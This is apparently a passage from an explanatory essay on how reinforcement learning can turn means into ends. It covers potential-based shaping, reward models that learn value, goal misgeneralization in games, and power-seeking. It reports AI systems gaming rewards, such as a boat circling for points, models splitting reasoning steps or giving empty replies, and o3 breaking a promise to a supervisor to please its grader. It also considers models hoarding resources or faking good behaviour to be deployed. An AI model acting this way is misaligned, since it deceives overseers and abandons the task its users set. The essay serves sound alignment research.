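If brains copy stored values into the reward function, as Rigoli suggests, this could keep a miser attached to money for life. Engineers who train AI systems do something similar, sometimes on purpose and sometimes without noticing, and doing so can change which behaviour earns the most reward.

Suppose a learner holds money that will buy food. Spending it brings a reward of 10 and ends the round. The discount factor γ is 0.9. An engineer adds a reward b for every step on which the learner keeps the money. Keeping it forever is worth b + 0.9b + 0.81b + … = 10b, so if b is more than 1, the learner does best by never spending. If the engineer sets b to the money's full stored value of 10, keeping the money forever is worth 100, ten times as much as the food.

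Extinction won't cure this learner, because the reward it expects really does arrive at every step.

### Rewards for progress

Engineers give rewards for means because ends can be hard to reach. A program that starts by acting at random may take a very long time to catch the bus, finish a shift, buy food and eat it, and it gets no reward to learn from until it has done all four. Giving small rewards along the way, a technique known as *reward shaping*, can speed up learning.

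An early experiment showed the danger of rewarding progress toward a goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and steer it to a goal. When they rewarded it for getting closer to the goal, it learned to ride in circles, because part of each circle brought the bicycle closer. If the penalty for riding away is smaller than the reward for riding back, the program gains reward on every lap, and reaching the goal would only stop it from collecting more.

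A year later, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way to reward progress without this side effect. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, describes their method. The engineer gives each state a number Φ (phi), called its potential, which works like height on a map. Each time the learner moves, it receives a bonus of

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

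on top of the ordinary reward. Ng and his colleagues proved that, under standard conditions, any policy that is best with these bonuses is also best without them.

The proof depends on terms that cancel. Suppose the learner goes from state S₀ to S₁ and then to S₂. The first bonus is γΦ(S₁) − Φ(S₀). The second comes one step later, so it is multiplied by γ and becomes γ²Φ(S₂) − γΦ(S₁). In the sum, γΦ(S₁) disappears. The same happens at every later step, so only −Φ(S₀) is left, as long as the final state has a potential of 0 or is so distant that discounting makes its potential negligible. Every policy starts from the same state, so the bonuses change every policy's total by the same amount and don't change the policies' ranking.

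If money has a potential of 10, for example, a learner that keeps it gets a bonus of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 at each step, which adds up to −10 after discounting. A learner that spends it gets 0 − 10 = −10 straight away. Both learners give back 10, but only the one that spends the money gets the food.

If Φ is the stored value, this bonus is the part of the prediction error that Sutton and Barto call conditioned reinforcement. A critic therefore already rewards progress in the harmless form, because it rewards a rise in value rather than the value itself.

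Wiewiora proved that a learner receiving these bonuses makes the same corrections as one that receives none but starts with its stored values raised by Φ. The bonus therefore acts as a first guess about value, which experience can correct if it's wrong. A reward given on every visit becomes part of what the learner is trying to maximize, so there is no error for experience to correct.

The theorem covers which policy is best but not how soon a learner will find it. Wiewiora warns that a badly chosen potential can slow learning, just as badly chosen starting values can. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by identifying all the changes to a reward function that preserve the best policies.

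Researchers still encountered the original problem long after 1999. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

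DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that wasn't potential-based, though they were the game's own score rather than a bonus the researchers had added. The points would have been harmless only if the boat had lost them each time it circled back.

### The climber who stays on the ridge

The boat earned a lot from its targets, so its behaviour is easy to understand. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a much smaller reward for a means can keep an agent from reaching the end.

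They measure success by the average reward per step over an unlimited time, without discounting. The value of a state is then the total amount by which the rewards that follow it exceed that average. Let r be the true reward, V* the value under the best policy, and r̂ (r-hat) the proxy reward, which is the one the agent actually receives. The proxy *conflates* reward and value if

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V*

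for some positive number c, some constant k, and some β greater than 0 and no greater than 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. At 1, the agent receives pure value in place of reward. The definition includes c and k because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, makes no difference to which policy is best.

The example has three states, which a mountaineer can illustrate. She waits for good weather in a valley, where the reward is 0. Each day, good weather comes with probability ε (epsilon), and she can then climb to a cold ridge, where the reward is −1. From the ridge she can go on to the summit, which brings a large reward M, and then she returns to the valley. She can also choose to stay in the valley or on the ridge.

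Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/100. A full trip takes 102 days on average: 100 in the valley, one on the ridge and one on the summit. It earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 a day. Staying on the ridge forever earns −1 a day, the worst possible result.

Now suppose that the proxy gives 1 for the ridge instead of −1. The full trip earns 1 + 20 = 21, or about 0.21 a day, but staying on the ridge earns 1 a day. The climber therefore gets the most proxy reward by never leaving the ridge. The summit's reward is still twenty times as large, but she can collect it only one day in 102, while she can collect the ridge's reward every day. Any proxy reward for the ridge above about 0.2, a hundredth of the summit's reward, has the same effect.

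Using a stored value as a reward produces such a proxy because the ridge has a high value. Someone standing there is one day from the summit, while someone in the valley probably has months to wait.

| | Valley | Ridge | Summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Value, compared with the valley | 0 | 18.6 | 19.8 |
| 95% reward, 5% value | 0 | −0.02 | 19.99 |
| 90% reward, 10% value | 0 | 0.96 | 19.98 |

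When stored value makes up 10 per cent of the mixture, the climber stays on the ridge. At 5 per cent it does no harm, and she still goes on to the summit. Her behaviour changes at about 6 per cent.

The theorem shows that no degree of conflation is safe in every version of this example. However small β is, an agent that maximises the proxy will stay at the means and earn −1 a step if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof shows that an ε below β/3 and an M above 9/β² are enough. For a β of 0.1, that means good weather on fewer than one day in 30 and a summit worth more than 900. These bounds are cautious, since the climber already stays on the ridge when the summit is worth 20. But the amount of conflation needed to do damage depends a good deal on the environment.

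Marklund and colleagues think that two conditions make an environment prone to this failure:

- Some states bring high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but they bring much less reward than average.

They have proved the theorem only for the three-state example and leave a general version for later work. They also expect their definition to be too strict for most real cases, because a real proxy is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

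Their hypothetical AI therapist shows how both conditions could hold in practice. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder may learn to resist washing their hands, first for a minute and then for longer. If the proxy rewards each short success, the therapist could earn more reward by repeating one-minute exercises than by curing the patient, because a cured patient stops coming. Similarly, if the proxy also rewards steps towards shutting down, an agent whose only purpose is to shut itself down may stay on to keep taking those steps.

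Using the ridge's stored value does no harm if the engineer rewards the climber for changes in value, as Ng and his colleagues recommended. Without discounting, the climber gets a bonus of 18.6 for reaching the ridge and another 1.2 for reaching the summit, then loses 19.8 on returning to the valley, so the bonuses for the whole trip add up to zero. If she stays on the ridge, she gets no further bonus and still loses 1 a day because of the cold.

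Treating means as rewards can also be useful. Animals seem to be born wanting food and play, which help them pass on their genes only indirectly. A common explanation, mentioned by Marklund and colleagues, is that an animal would learn far too slowly if it had to work out the value of food from how many descendants it had.

### How a reward model learns value

Engineers can end up rewarding the ridge without ever deciding to. When they can't write down what they want, they often have a program learn it from people's choices. A person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The program then fits a *reward model*, which gives each state a reward so that the clips people choose tend to have the higher totals. In the usual method, the probability of choosing the first clip is

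σ(total reward in the first clip − total reward in the second)

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the totals are the same.

This formula assumes that people judge a clip only by what happens in it. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) give the example of a robot on a grid with treasure in one corner. The only reward comes from reaching the treasure, so the formula treats all clips that stop short of it as equally good. But a person would prefer a clip in which the robot moves towards the treasure to one in which it moves away.

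Marklund and colleagues model this person as adding the value of the clip's last state to the rewards in the clip. Suppose two clips start in the valley, but one ends on the ridge and the other in the valley. The reward at the start is the same in both and cancels out, so the person's choice depends on V*(ridge) − V*(valley), which is 18.6. The reward model can fit the same choice only through r̂(ridge) − r̂(valley), so with enough data that difference will also be 18.6.

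Their second theorem generalizes this result. It assumes unlimited data, that people always compare two single steps from the same state, and that the comparisons connect all the states, directly or through other states. The learned reward then equals the value plus a constant, and β is 1. For the climber, staying on the ridge now brings a reward of 18.6 a day, and the full trip only about 0.38.

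A third theorem shows that this leads to the worst result in the three-state example whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 when ε is 1/100. The ridge carries a penalty of 1, so the learned reward fails in nearly every case where the summit is worth reaching.

These two results rest on strong assumptions. The third requires people to know the true value of each state under the best policy. Longer clips also give more weight to the rewards people see, so the reward model learns a mixture of reward and value instead of value alone. The climber's example suggests that even a mixture can still cause problems.

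People may also choose in a less harmful way, by judging an action against the best one available, as in 2024 work by W. Bradley Knox and others that Marklund and colleagues discuss. For the climber, going on from the ridge would then score 0 and staying there about −1.2, so the best policy remains the same. But in Knox's tests, agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated such scores.

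Methods that learn from what people do, rather than from their choices between clips, can make the same mistake. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, confuses reward with value. For example, it may infer from someone getting vaccinated that they like vaccinations.

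Van Roy describes one remedy, an alternative model of choice that he and Marklund proposed in 2024. It has separate terms for the rewards in a clip and the value of its last state, so a program can learn both from people's choices and then train the agent on the reward alone. Marklund and colleagues caution that separating the two perfectly may be too difficult.

### The agent on the ladder

The main example from a real system comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents on nine games using learned reward models instead of the games' scores. In one game, Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. According to Marklund and colleagues, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. The reward model had apparently learned that the top of the ladder was good, and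 the agent could be there any number of times but could finish the level only once.

The ladder example is weaker evidence than it seems. Ibarz and colleagues don't discuss it in their text. They did find that agents exploited reward models in Montezuma's Revenge and two other games, with the predicted reward rising while the real score collapsed. But this lasted only when they had stopped updating the reward model, and the models in those tests seem to have learned from simulated choices between clips. Those choices were based on game score alone, so they didn't include expectations about the future that the model could have learned as reward.

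Ibarz and colleagues' experiments with human judges are more relevant. The judges compared clips of about 1.7 seconds, which is too short to show much of what an action leads to. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit when play restarted. Judges also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a useful direction. They meant this as encouragement, but it created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless movements.

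Both results are what one would expect if the reward model had learned value as reward, because hitting the ball and exploring are means to a better score. However, Ibarz and colleagues had only one run with human judges to examine in each game, and the judges' mistakes caused some of the trouble.

### Paying for steps of reasoning

The question arises again when language models are trained to solve mathematical problems. The simplest method is to reward the model when its final answer is correct. But a long solution may contain dozens of steps, and a single reward at the end gives little information about which ones helped. A *process reward model*, usually another language model, scores each step instead. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the process reward model rewards steps that merely look plausible, the model being trained may learn to sound right while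 becoming less reliable.

The way the training program combines the scores strongly affects the results. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) first used the standard method of adding up the rewards still to come. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model averaged about 30 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5 per cent before this training.

In one of the model's solutions, the first three steps planned an approach and the other six tried to carry it out. The planning steps got high scores, while the later steps contained errors and some got negative scores. Adding up the scores made planning more likely and solving less likely, so the model learned to think about problems without solving them. Like the climber, it could collect rewards for approaching the end and avoid the difficult part.

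Cheng and colleagues then replaced the sum with the minimum, so that a solution's value was the lowest score among its remaining steps. If every step scores 0.9, ten more such steps raise the sum by 9 but leave the minimum at 0.9. With this change, the model averaged 49.3 per cent, slightly above the 48.3 per cent it averaged when they rewarded only correct final answers. It also needed about a third as much training to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. But around training step 270, it began to exploit the scores in another way, by giving empty or irrelevant replies such as "Happy Birthday", which the process reward model rated highly.

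Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found in *ScalePRM* that two other ways of rewarding steps led to opposite tricks. One rule based 40 per cent of the reward on the share of steps that the process reward model judged correct. Suppose that a solution has three correct steps and one wrong one, a share of 75 per cent. If the language model splits each correct step into three, the share rises to 90 per cent, though the mistake remains. Their models learned to do this. Another rule divided the reward for each step by the number of steps, and the models learned to put the whole solution into a single step.

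| How the steps counted | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | Plan without solving |
| Lowest score | Give empty or irrelevant replies, much later in training |
| Share of steps judged correct | Split simple operations into many steps |
| Each score divided by the number of steps | Write the solution as a single step |

Not all of these are cases of a means becoming an end. "Happy Birthday" isn't a step towards any answer, so rewarding it is just an error in the process reward model. Splitting up steps is closer to the ridge example, because it earns extra reward even if every small step is correct.

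Checking the steps can still help if the model isn't rewarded separately for each one. Of the versions that Rahman and colleagues tested on all six of their benchmarks, the most successful used a process reward model to check every step but based the reward only on that model's final verdict on the whole solution. It averaged 47.4 per cent, compared with 43.9 per cent when the reward depended only on matching the known answer. Both groups worked with small models and with mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

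*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that every shaping reward gives a model something new to exploit. In principle, potential-based bonuses are an exception. Suppose a score estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in a correct answer, and the bonus for each step is the change in that estimate. A step that raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.7 gets a bonus of 0.2, and padding that leaves it at 0.7 gets nothing. Even a trick that wrongly raises the estimate gains nothing overall, because the bonus is subtracted when the solution ends.

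The reward for the final answer then determines which solutions are best, so it has to be accurate. Cheng and colleagues found that even a few reliable answers made a large difference. When they combined the step scores with known answers for a tenth of the problems, still using the minimum, training remained stable and the average rose to 53.3 per cent.

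## What does the mechanism predict for trained AI agents?

The boat in CoastRunners kept circling because the targets brought it points. But an agent might also become attached to a means that never brings reward, as the learner in the earlier example did with money. If AI agents learn in a similar way, an agent whose developers reward only finished tasks might keep collecting money, keys or computing power after they stop being useful.

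How far this carries over depends on the training method, since some of the methods that developers use never store values.

### Training with and without a critic

Many AI agents learn through *proximal policy optimization*, or PPO, an actor–critic method that limits how far each update can change the policy. PPO is usually run with a setting, similar to the λ of temporal-difference learning, that controls how much the actor learns from the critic's stored values instead of the final outcome. A lower setting gives the stored values more weight.

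Developers normally stop using the critic once training ends, so the value it stored for money no longer affects what the agent does. The agent keeps only the tendencies that the critic helped to train. AlphaZero is an exception, because it uses its value network to choose moves while it plays.

For language models, many developers use *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which has no critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the training program gives each one a reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, write the score of answer i as

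Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, r̄ is the group's mean reward, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. Training makes every step of an answer more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all the answers earn the same reward, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

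Suppose a model makes four attempts at getting food, with a reward of 1 for success.

| Attempt | Gets money? | Gets food? | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Yes | No, the shop is shut | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | No | No | 0 | −1 |

The scores of the three attempts in which the model got money add up to 1, so training makes getting money more likely. GRPO weakens every step of the third attempt, including the work, whereas an actor–critic learner could have strengthened working as soon as the model was paid. The model still learns a habit of getting money, even though money never becomes a conditioned reinforcer. If Hayden and Niv are right, people might similarly store actions without storing values.

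The same arithmetic applies to any trait of an answer. Soubki and colleagues show that a round of training changes a trait's frequency by the covariance between the trait and ω (omega), the factor by which training multiplies each answer's probability. Suppose the four attempts are equally likely, and training multiplies the probability of each success by 1.2 and of each failure by 0.8. The share of attempts that include getting money then rises from 0.75 to (1.2 + 1.2 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.8.

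George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe natural selection. It is the same whether a trait causes success or merely accompanies it. For example, when a Soviet geneticist bred foxes only for tameness, they also developed floppy ears.

A habit can also be harder for a trained model to lose than for a rat. Extinction requires further learning, and developers usually keep a model's weights fixed while people use it. The shop could be shut in a thousand separate conversations, and the model would be just as likely to earn money in the next. Within one conversation, though, it can read that the shop is shut and change its plan.

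Further training might remove the habit, but perhaps too late. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) mentions an agent that learned to chop down trees. It kept learning as it worked, but felled every tree before it discovered that it should leave some to regrow.

### What to expect

If training strengthens whatever usually leads to reward, four things should follow:

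- An agent should collect more of a means than it needs, if collecting extra never cost it anything in training.
- It should seek the means where the means is useless, if the situation looks like those where it was useful.
- It should be more strongly attracted to a means that paid off in many different tasks.
- It should be less attracted to a means if training often separated the means from the end.

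None of these predictions requires a stored value, since GRPO could produce all four effects without a critic. If the predictions are correct, trained agents become attached to means, but it would take more evidence to show that cached values are the reason.

### Keys and chests

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known test of whether agents collect too much of a means. They used PPO to train agents to play simple video games from screen pixels, then changed the games. They call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

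One game was a maze with keys and chests. The agent picked up a key by touching it. If it then touched a chest, the chest opened and used up the key. Only opening chests brought a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, and in the test there were twice as many keys as chests.

In the test, the agents routinely went out of their way to gather all the keys before opening the last chests, although they could use only half of the keys. This delayed the remaining rewards and so lowered the agents' discounted return. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

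The agents had never seen a spare key in training, so what looks like hoarding may be ignorance, like that of the driver who hasn't heard about the earthquake. Suppose a training maze had three keys and six chests. Each key would open a chest, so gathering every key would be the best policy, and a critic that valued each key as much as opening one chest would be correct. In a test maze with six keys and three chests, the last three keys would be worth nothing, but nothing in training could have taught the agent this.

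The keys displayed in the corner fit this reading less well, because no agent had opened a chest by chasing them. Perhaps the sight of a key had become attractive, or perhaps the network couldn't distinguish a key in the display from a key in the maze.

A better test would include spare keys in some of the training mazes, so that the agent could learn when to stop collecting them. If it still gathered useless keys afterwards, ignorance would be a much less likely explanation. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to pursue keys because keys offered more frequent signs of success than chests did. That would make a means easier to learn as a goal than the end it serves, even when the reward function is correct.

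### The coin and the wall

Separating a means from its end during training can work very well. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts on the left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training, so moving right was a reliable means of getting it. When they later put the coin somewhere else, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level.

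Moving the coin in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced this error. In those levels, an agent that ran past the coin earned less than one that went to it, and the agent could see where the coin was. Even agents that had never seen a moved coin in training picked it up somewhat more often than they would have hit an invisible one by accident, so they hadn't ignored it completely.

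A small amount of variation isn't always enough. In another game, a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

The length of training may matter too. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent trained in a maze with cheese in the top left corner about a third of the time and anywhere in the maze otherwise. The agent first moved up and left, then learned to head for the corner, passing through the cheese if it could. If training had stopped at this second stage, the agent would have seemed to prefer the corner. Only later did it learn to go straight to the cheese.

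Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the actor had adopted the critic's values. The critic in CoinRun gave high values to states at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. Its values were highest when the agent was touching the final wall, so the researchers made that wall passable. If the actor had sought what the critic valued, it would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. But it went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

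Although the actor and the critic had trained on the same levels, the critic had therefore learned to value a place, while the actor had learned to move in one direction. In training, a level ended when the agent reached the coin, so the actor never needed to learn when to stop. This counts against the simple view that a trained agent pursues whatever its critic came to value.

Some cases of goal misgeneralization don't involve means. In another maze, agents that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Training had left open whether the colour or the shape mattered, and being yellow isn't a means of reaching a line.

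### A key that opens nothing

A language model can be told the task in its instructions, so there is less reason to expect it to confuse a key with the goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in small mazes written out as text. The model could see the whole maze and moved one square at a time towards a goal.

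When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. With the door removed but the key left in place, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. Of its moves that weren't on a shortest route, 75 per cent took it towards the key.

In a third kind of maze, two routes to the goal were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same maze without the key.

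These effects are modest. In the maze without a door, about 97 per cent of the model's moves were on a shortest route, so the 75 per cent figure is based on a small number of mistakes, and some wrong moves would lead towards the key by chance. When two routes are equally short, picking up a key on one of them adds no moves. The instructions also explained what keys and doors do, which may have suggested that a key could be worth having, although the model's input showed that there was no door.

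Arghal and colleagues think the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. That is close to John Gay's explanation of the love of money, but the association could have come from text about games rather than from any reward. The researchers didn't train the model to use keys, and they didn't compare it with a version trained without reinforcement learning. The result fits the prediction that agents seek a useless means, but it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning contributed to it.

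### Following hints that are wrong

Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four possible answers, and told it that another person had suggested one of them. Only a correct answer earned a reward, so following the suggestion was at best a means of finding that answer. They varied how often this means worked.

The hints were correct 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the training run. The researchers tested each model on 512 questions with wrong hints and checked whether changing the hint changed the answer. Models trained with hints that were correct at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint, while the hints had almost no effect on the other models.

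Even though the hints were wrong half the time, following them was still the best option for a model that was mostly guessing. Always following the hints would make it right half the time. Always picking one of the other three options at random would make it right only a sixth of the time, because that pick is correct in a third of the cases where the hint is wrong.

| Hints correct in training | Score from following | Score from guessing another option | Followed wrong hints in the test? |
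|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.30 | Hardly at all |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | Hardly at all |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.17 | Almost always |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.08 | Almost always |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.03 | Almost always |

The scores in the table were calculated on the assumption that the model couldn't do the sums. That is plausible, since the model was small and had to reply with a single letter, which left it no room to write out the steps. A model that could do the arithmetic would have been right every time by ignoring the hints.

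This may be why separating the means from the end in 2 per cent of levels made such a difference in CoinRun, while giving wrong hints half the time made no difference here. The CoinRun agent could see the coin and learn to go to it. Separation seems to help only if the agent can find a better way to reach the end.

The test also shows a habit without a cached value. GRPO had no critic that could have stored a value for agreeing with people, and the reward never depended on agreement. But the model presumably couldn't detect that the hints in the test were wrong, so its behaviour doesn't show that it would follow a hint it could recognise as useless.

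### Power in every task

Keys are useful in a few games, but money, information and influence are useful for almost anything. Ngo and colleagues argue that agents could therefore come to value these resources for their own sake. Training tends to produce goals that consistently correlate with reward, and many real tasks require an agent to acquire resources. An agent might learn to want them just as humans evolved to want social approval, which helped their ancestors reproduce.

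They say a policy has a goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to certain outcomes. In a note, they add that a strict reading of "consistently" would require the agent to pursue the outcome even when it isn't useful for anything else. On that reading, only an end counts as a goal, and the test for a goal is essentially devaluation.

They cite a definition by Alexander Turner and colleagues, in which a state's power is its average value across a wide range of reward functions. Suppose an agent trains on ten tasks, each with a different final reward worth 10. If money can buy the final reward in every task, having money has an average value of 10. If a loaf of bread earns the reward in only one task, having the loaf has an average value of 1. An agent that doesn't yet know what a new task will reward has good reason to get money first.

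More varied training could strengthen this effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model is at first 100 times as likely to use a trick that works in one task as to use a general strategy, such as acquiring resources. Each round of training doubles the weight of whatever succeeded. After ten rounds on a single task, both weights have doubled ten times, so the trick is still 100 times as likely. If the ten rounds instead cover ten tasks, each with its own trick, each trick doubles only once while the general strategy doubles ten times. Each trick's weight grows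 from 100 to 200 and the general strategy's from 1 to 1,024, so the general strategy is now about five times as likely as the trick in any one task.

Variety in training breaks the link between the coin and the right-hand wall, because the coin is no longer always at the wall, but it leaves the link between resources and success largely intact, because resources are useful in most tasks. The method that corrected the CoinRun agent might therefore strengthen an agent's attachment to power.

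Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, considers this possibility for the advanced AI in the "AI 2027" scenario. He suggests that an AI might develop a drive to accumulate resources, a drive like curiosity, or even something like boredom, since repetitive situations are often traps. He also objects that such goals are only a small part of the goals that correlate with reward in training, and that the developers' intended goals correlate with it too, so the AI might just as well learn those.

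Kokotajlo and two colleagues gave estimates of 50, 80 and 50 per cent for the chance that such an AI's goals would prominently include some stand-in for reward. These estimates cover every kind of stand-in, including a liking for high scores picked up from video games, so none of the three was estimating the chance of a desire for power in particular.

Some AI safety researchers think the risk is greatest late in training. On this view, a language model's early goals come mostly from human writing and are fairly benign. Later, developers may train it on tasks that reward ruthless strategies, such as running a simulated business. The model could learn to use these strategies only to succeed at the task, or it could come to value power for its own sake.

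An important reply is that seeking power within a task is different from wanting it in the long run. A model that takes over a market in a simulated business may not care what happens after the simulation ends. Only a model that wanted lasting power would have reason to behave well in training so that its developers trust and deploy it.

The temporal-difference rule gives this reply some support. If money takes one step to spend, money held on the last step of a task has a value of 0, because no reward can follow. An agent that knows how much time is left should learn to stop earning and start spending. This changes if the developers score the agent by its final bank balance, because the reward function then rewards money directly.

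But an agent can pursue a goal beyond the setting in which it learned it. Ngo and colleagues point out that people grow up seeking approval from those around them, and then use social media to seek it from millions. They also mention InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French. A model that had learned to acquire resources in thousands of short tasks might also acquire them in a long one, though this leaves open whether it would still value them after the task was over.

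The evidence so far doesn't show whether models seek power as a means or as an end, because a model that wanted power purely as a means would also behave in the ways observed. One study that Ngo and colleagues review found that larger language models, and those with more training from human feedback, more often said they wanted to acquire resources and avoid changes to their goals. Another found that models trained to get high scores in text-based games took the most power-seeking actions.

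There is a little evidence on how far such learning spreads. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports experiments in which language models learned to exploit loopholes in four games. The exploits carried over to other settings in limited ways, and in several cases they lasted longer when learned by reinforcement than by imitating another model. Exploiting a loophole isn't the same as seeking power, but the result suggests that habits learned from reward can be fairly persistent without spreading everywhere.

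### Wanting the reward itself

Finding out what earns reward and doing it may be the strategy that works in the most tasks. Money helps only where it can buy something, but getting a high score from the grader, the program that evaluates the answers, helps in every task. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that varied training should make this reward-seeking more likely even if it is very rare at the start, though the rarer it is, the more varied the training must be.

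An agent that wanted reward would treat everything else as a means. Unlike a miser, it would stop pursuing money once it learned that money no longer led to reward.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found behaviour of this kind in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They used versions saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They further trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained another copy on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want tasks finished at all costs. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what the leaders want, never how an AI had behaved.

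Each model then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. Breaking the promise was the way to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after reading that the grader rewards finishing | Broke it after reading that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

This is much like a devaluation experiment. The documents changed whether the grader valued finishing the task, without rewarding or punishing the model for breaking promises. If late training had made finishing tasks a fixed habit, or an end, the model should have kept breaking its promise in both cases. Instead, it mostly stopped when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. Longer training had made the model more responsive to the rewards its actions would bring, whereas it had made the rats discussed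 by Daw and colleagues less responsive.

The pattern also appeared in a second test, which tempted the models to falsify a report, and in choices that hardly matter, such as which quotation marks to use in computer code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, company leaders or European law. Their choices between those three changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear in some of these tests and uncertain in others.

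The documents may have affected the models in ways besides changing their beliefs about the grader. In the early version, for example, both sets of documents made the model break its promise less often than before, perhaps because training on so much text about honesty made honesty more salient. Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular authority. The method usually identified the right authority but did poorly on the model trained to please users.

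The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. It differs from the model in the original experiment in many ways, including how its developers trained it, so it isn't clear why the results differ.

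Even for o3, the experiment doesn't show whether the model wanted the grader's approval for its own sake. A model could seek approval as a means, for instance to stop its developers from changing its goals. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both motives as reward-seeking, because they look the same as long as a grader is present. To tell them apart, one would have to make approval useless as a means and see whether the model still sought it.

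### A devaluation test for language models

Each of these experiments has part of what a devaluation test needs. Arghal and colleagues used an object that was plainly useless, but hadn't trained the model to collect it. Soubki and colleagues trained their model on a means, but didn't tell it when the means stopped working. Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed an outcome was worth, but tested an action that already made sense as a way to finish the task, whereas Parkinson's rats had to do something new to get the light.

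A fuller test could start with an invented object, say a blue disc, since a language model already associates coins and keys with being useful. Developers would train a model on many tasks in which blue discs unlock the files it needs, and reward it only for finishing the tasks. Red discs would appear just as often and do nothing.

The developers would then stop training and tell the model that blue discs no longer unlock anything. They would let it try one and ask what a disc can do, to check that it knew this. Finally, they would give it a new tool that does nothing but produce discs. Each use would take up a step the model could have spent on its task.

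| What the model learned | Still collects blue discs in the old way? | Uses the new tool to get blue discs? |
|---|---|---|
| Discs are a means to the files | No | No |
| A habit of picking up discs | Yes | No |
| Discs are worth having | Yes | Yes |
| Pleasing the grader is worth it | Only if it thinks the grader counts discs | Only if it thinks the grader counts discs |

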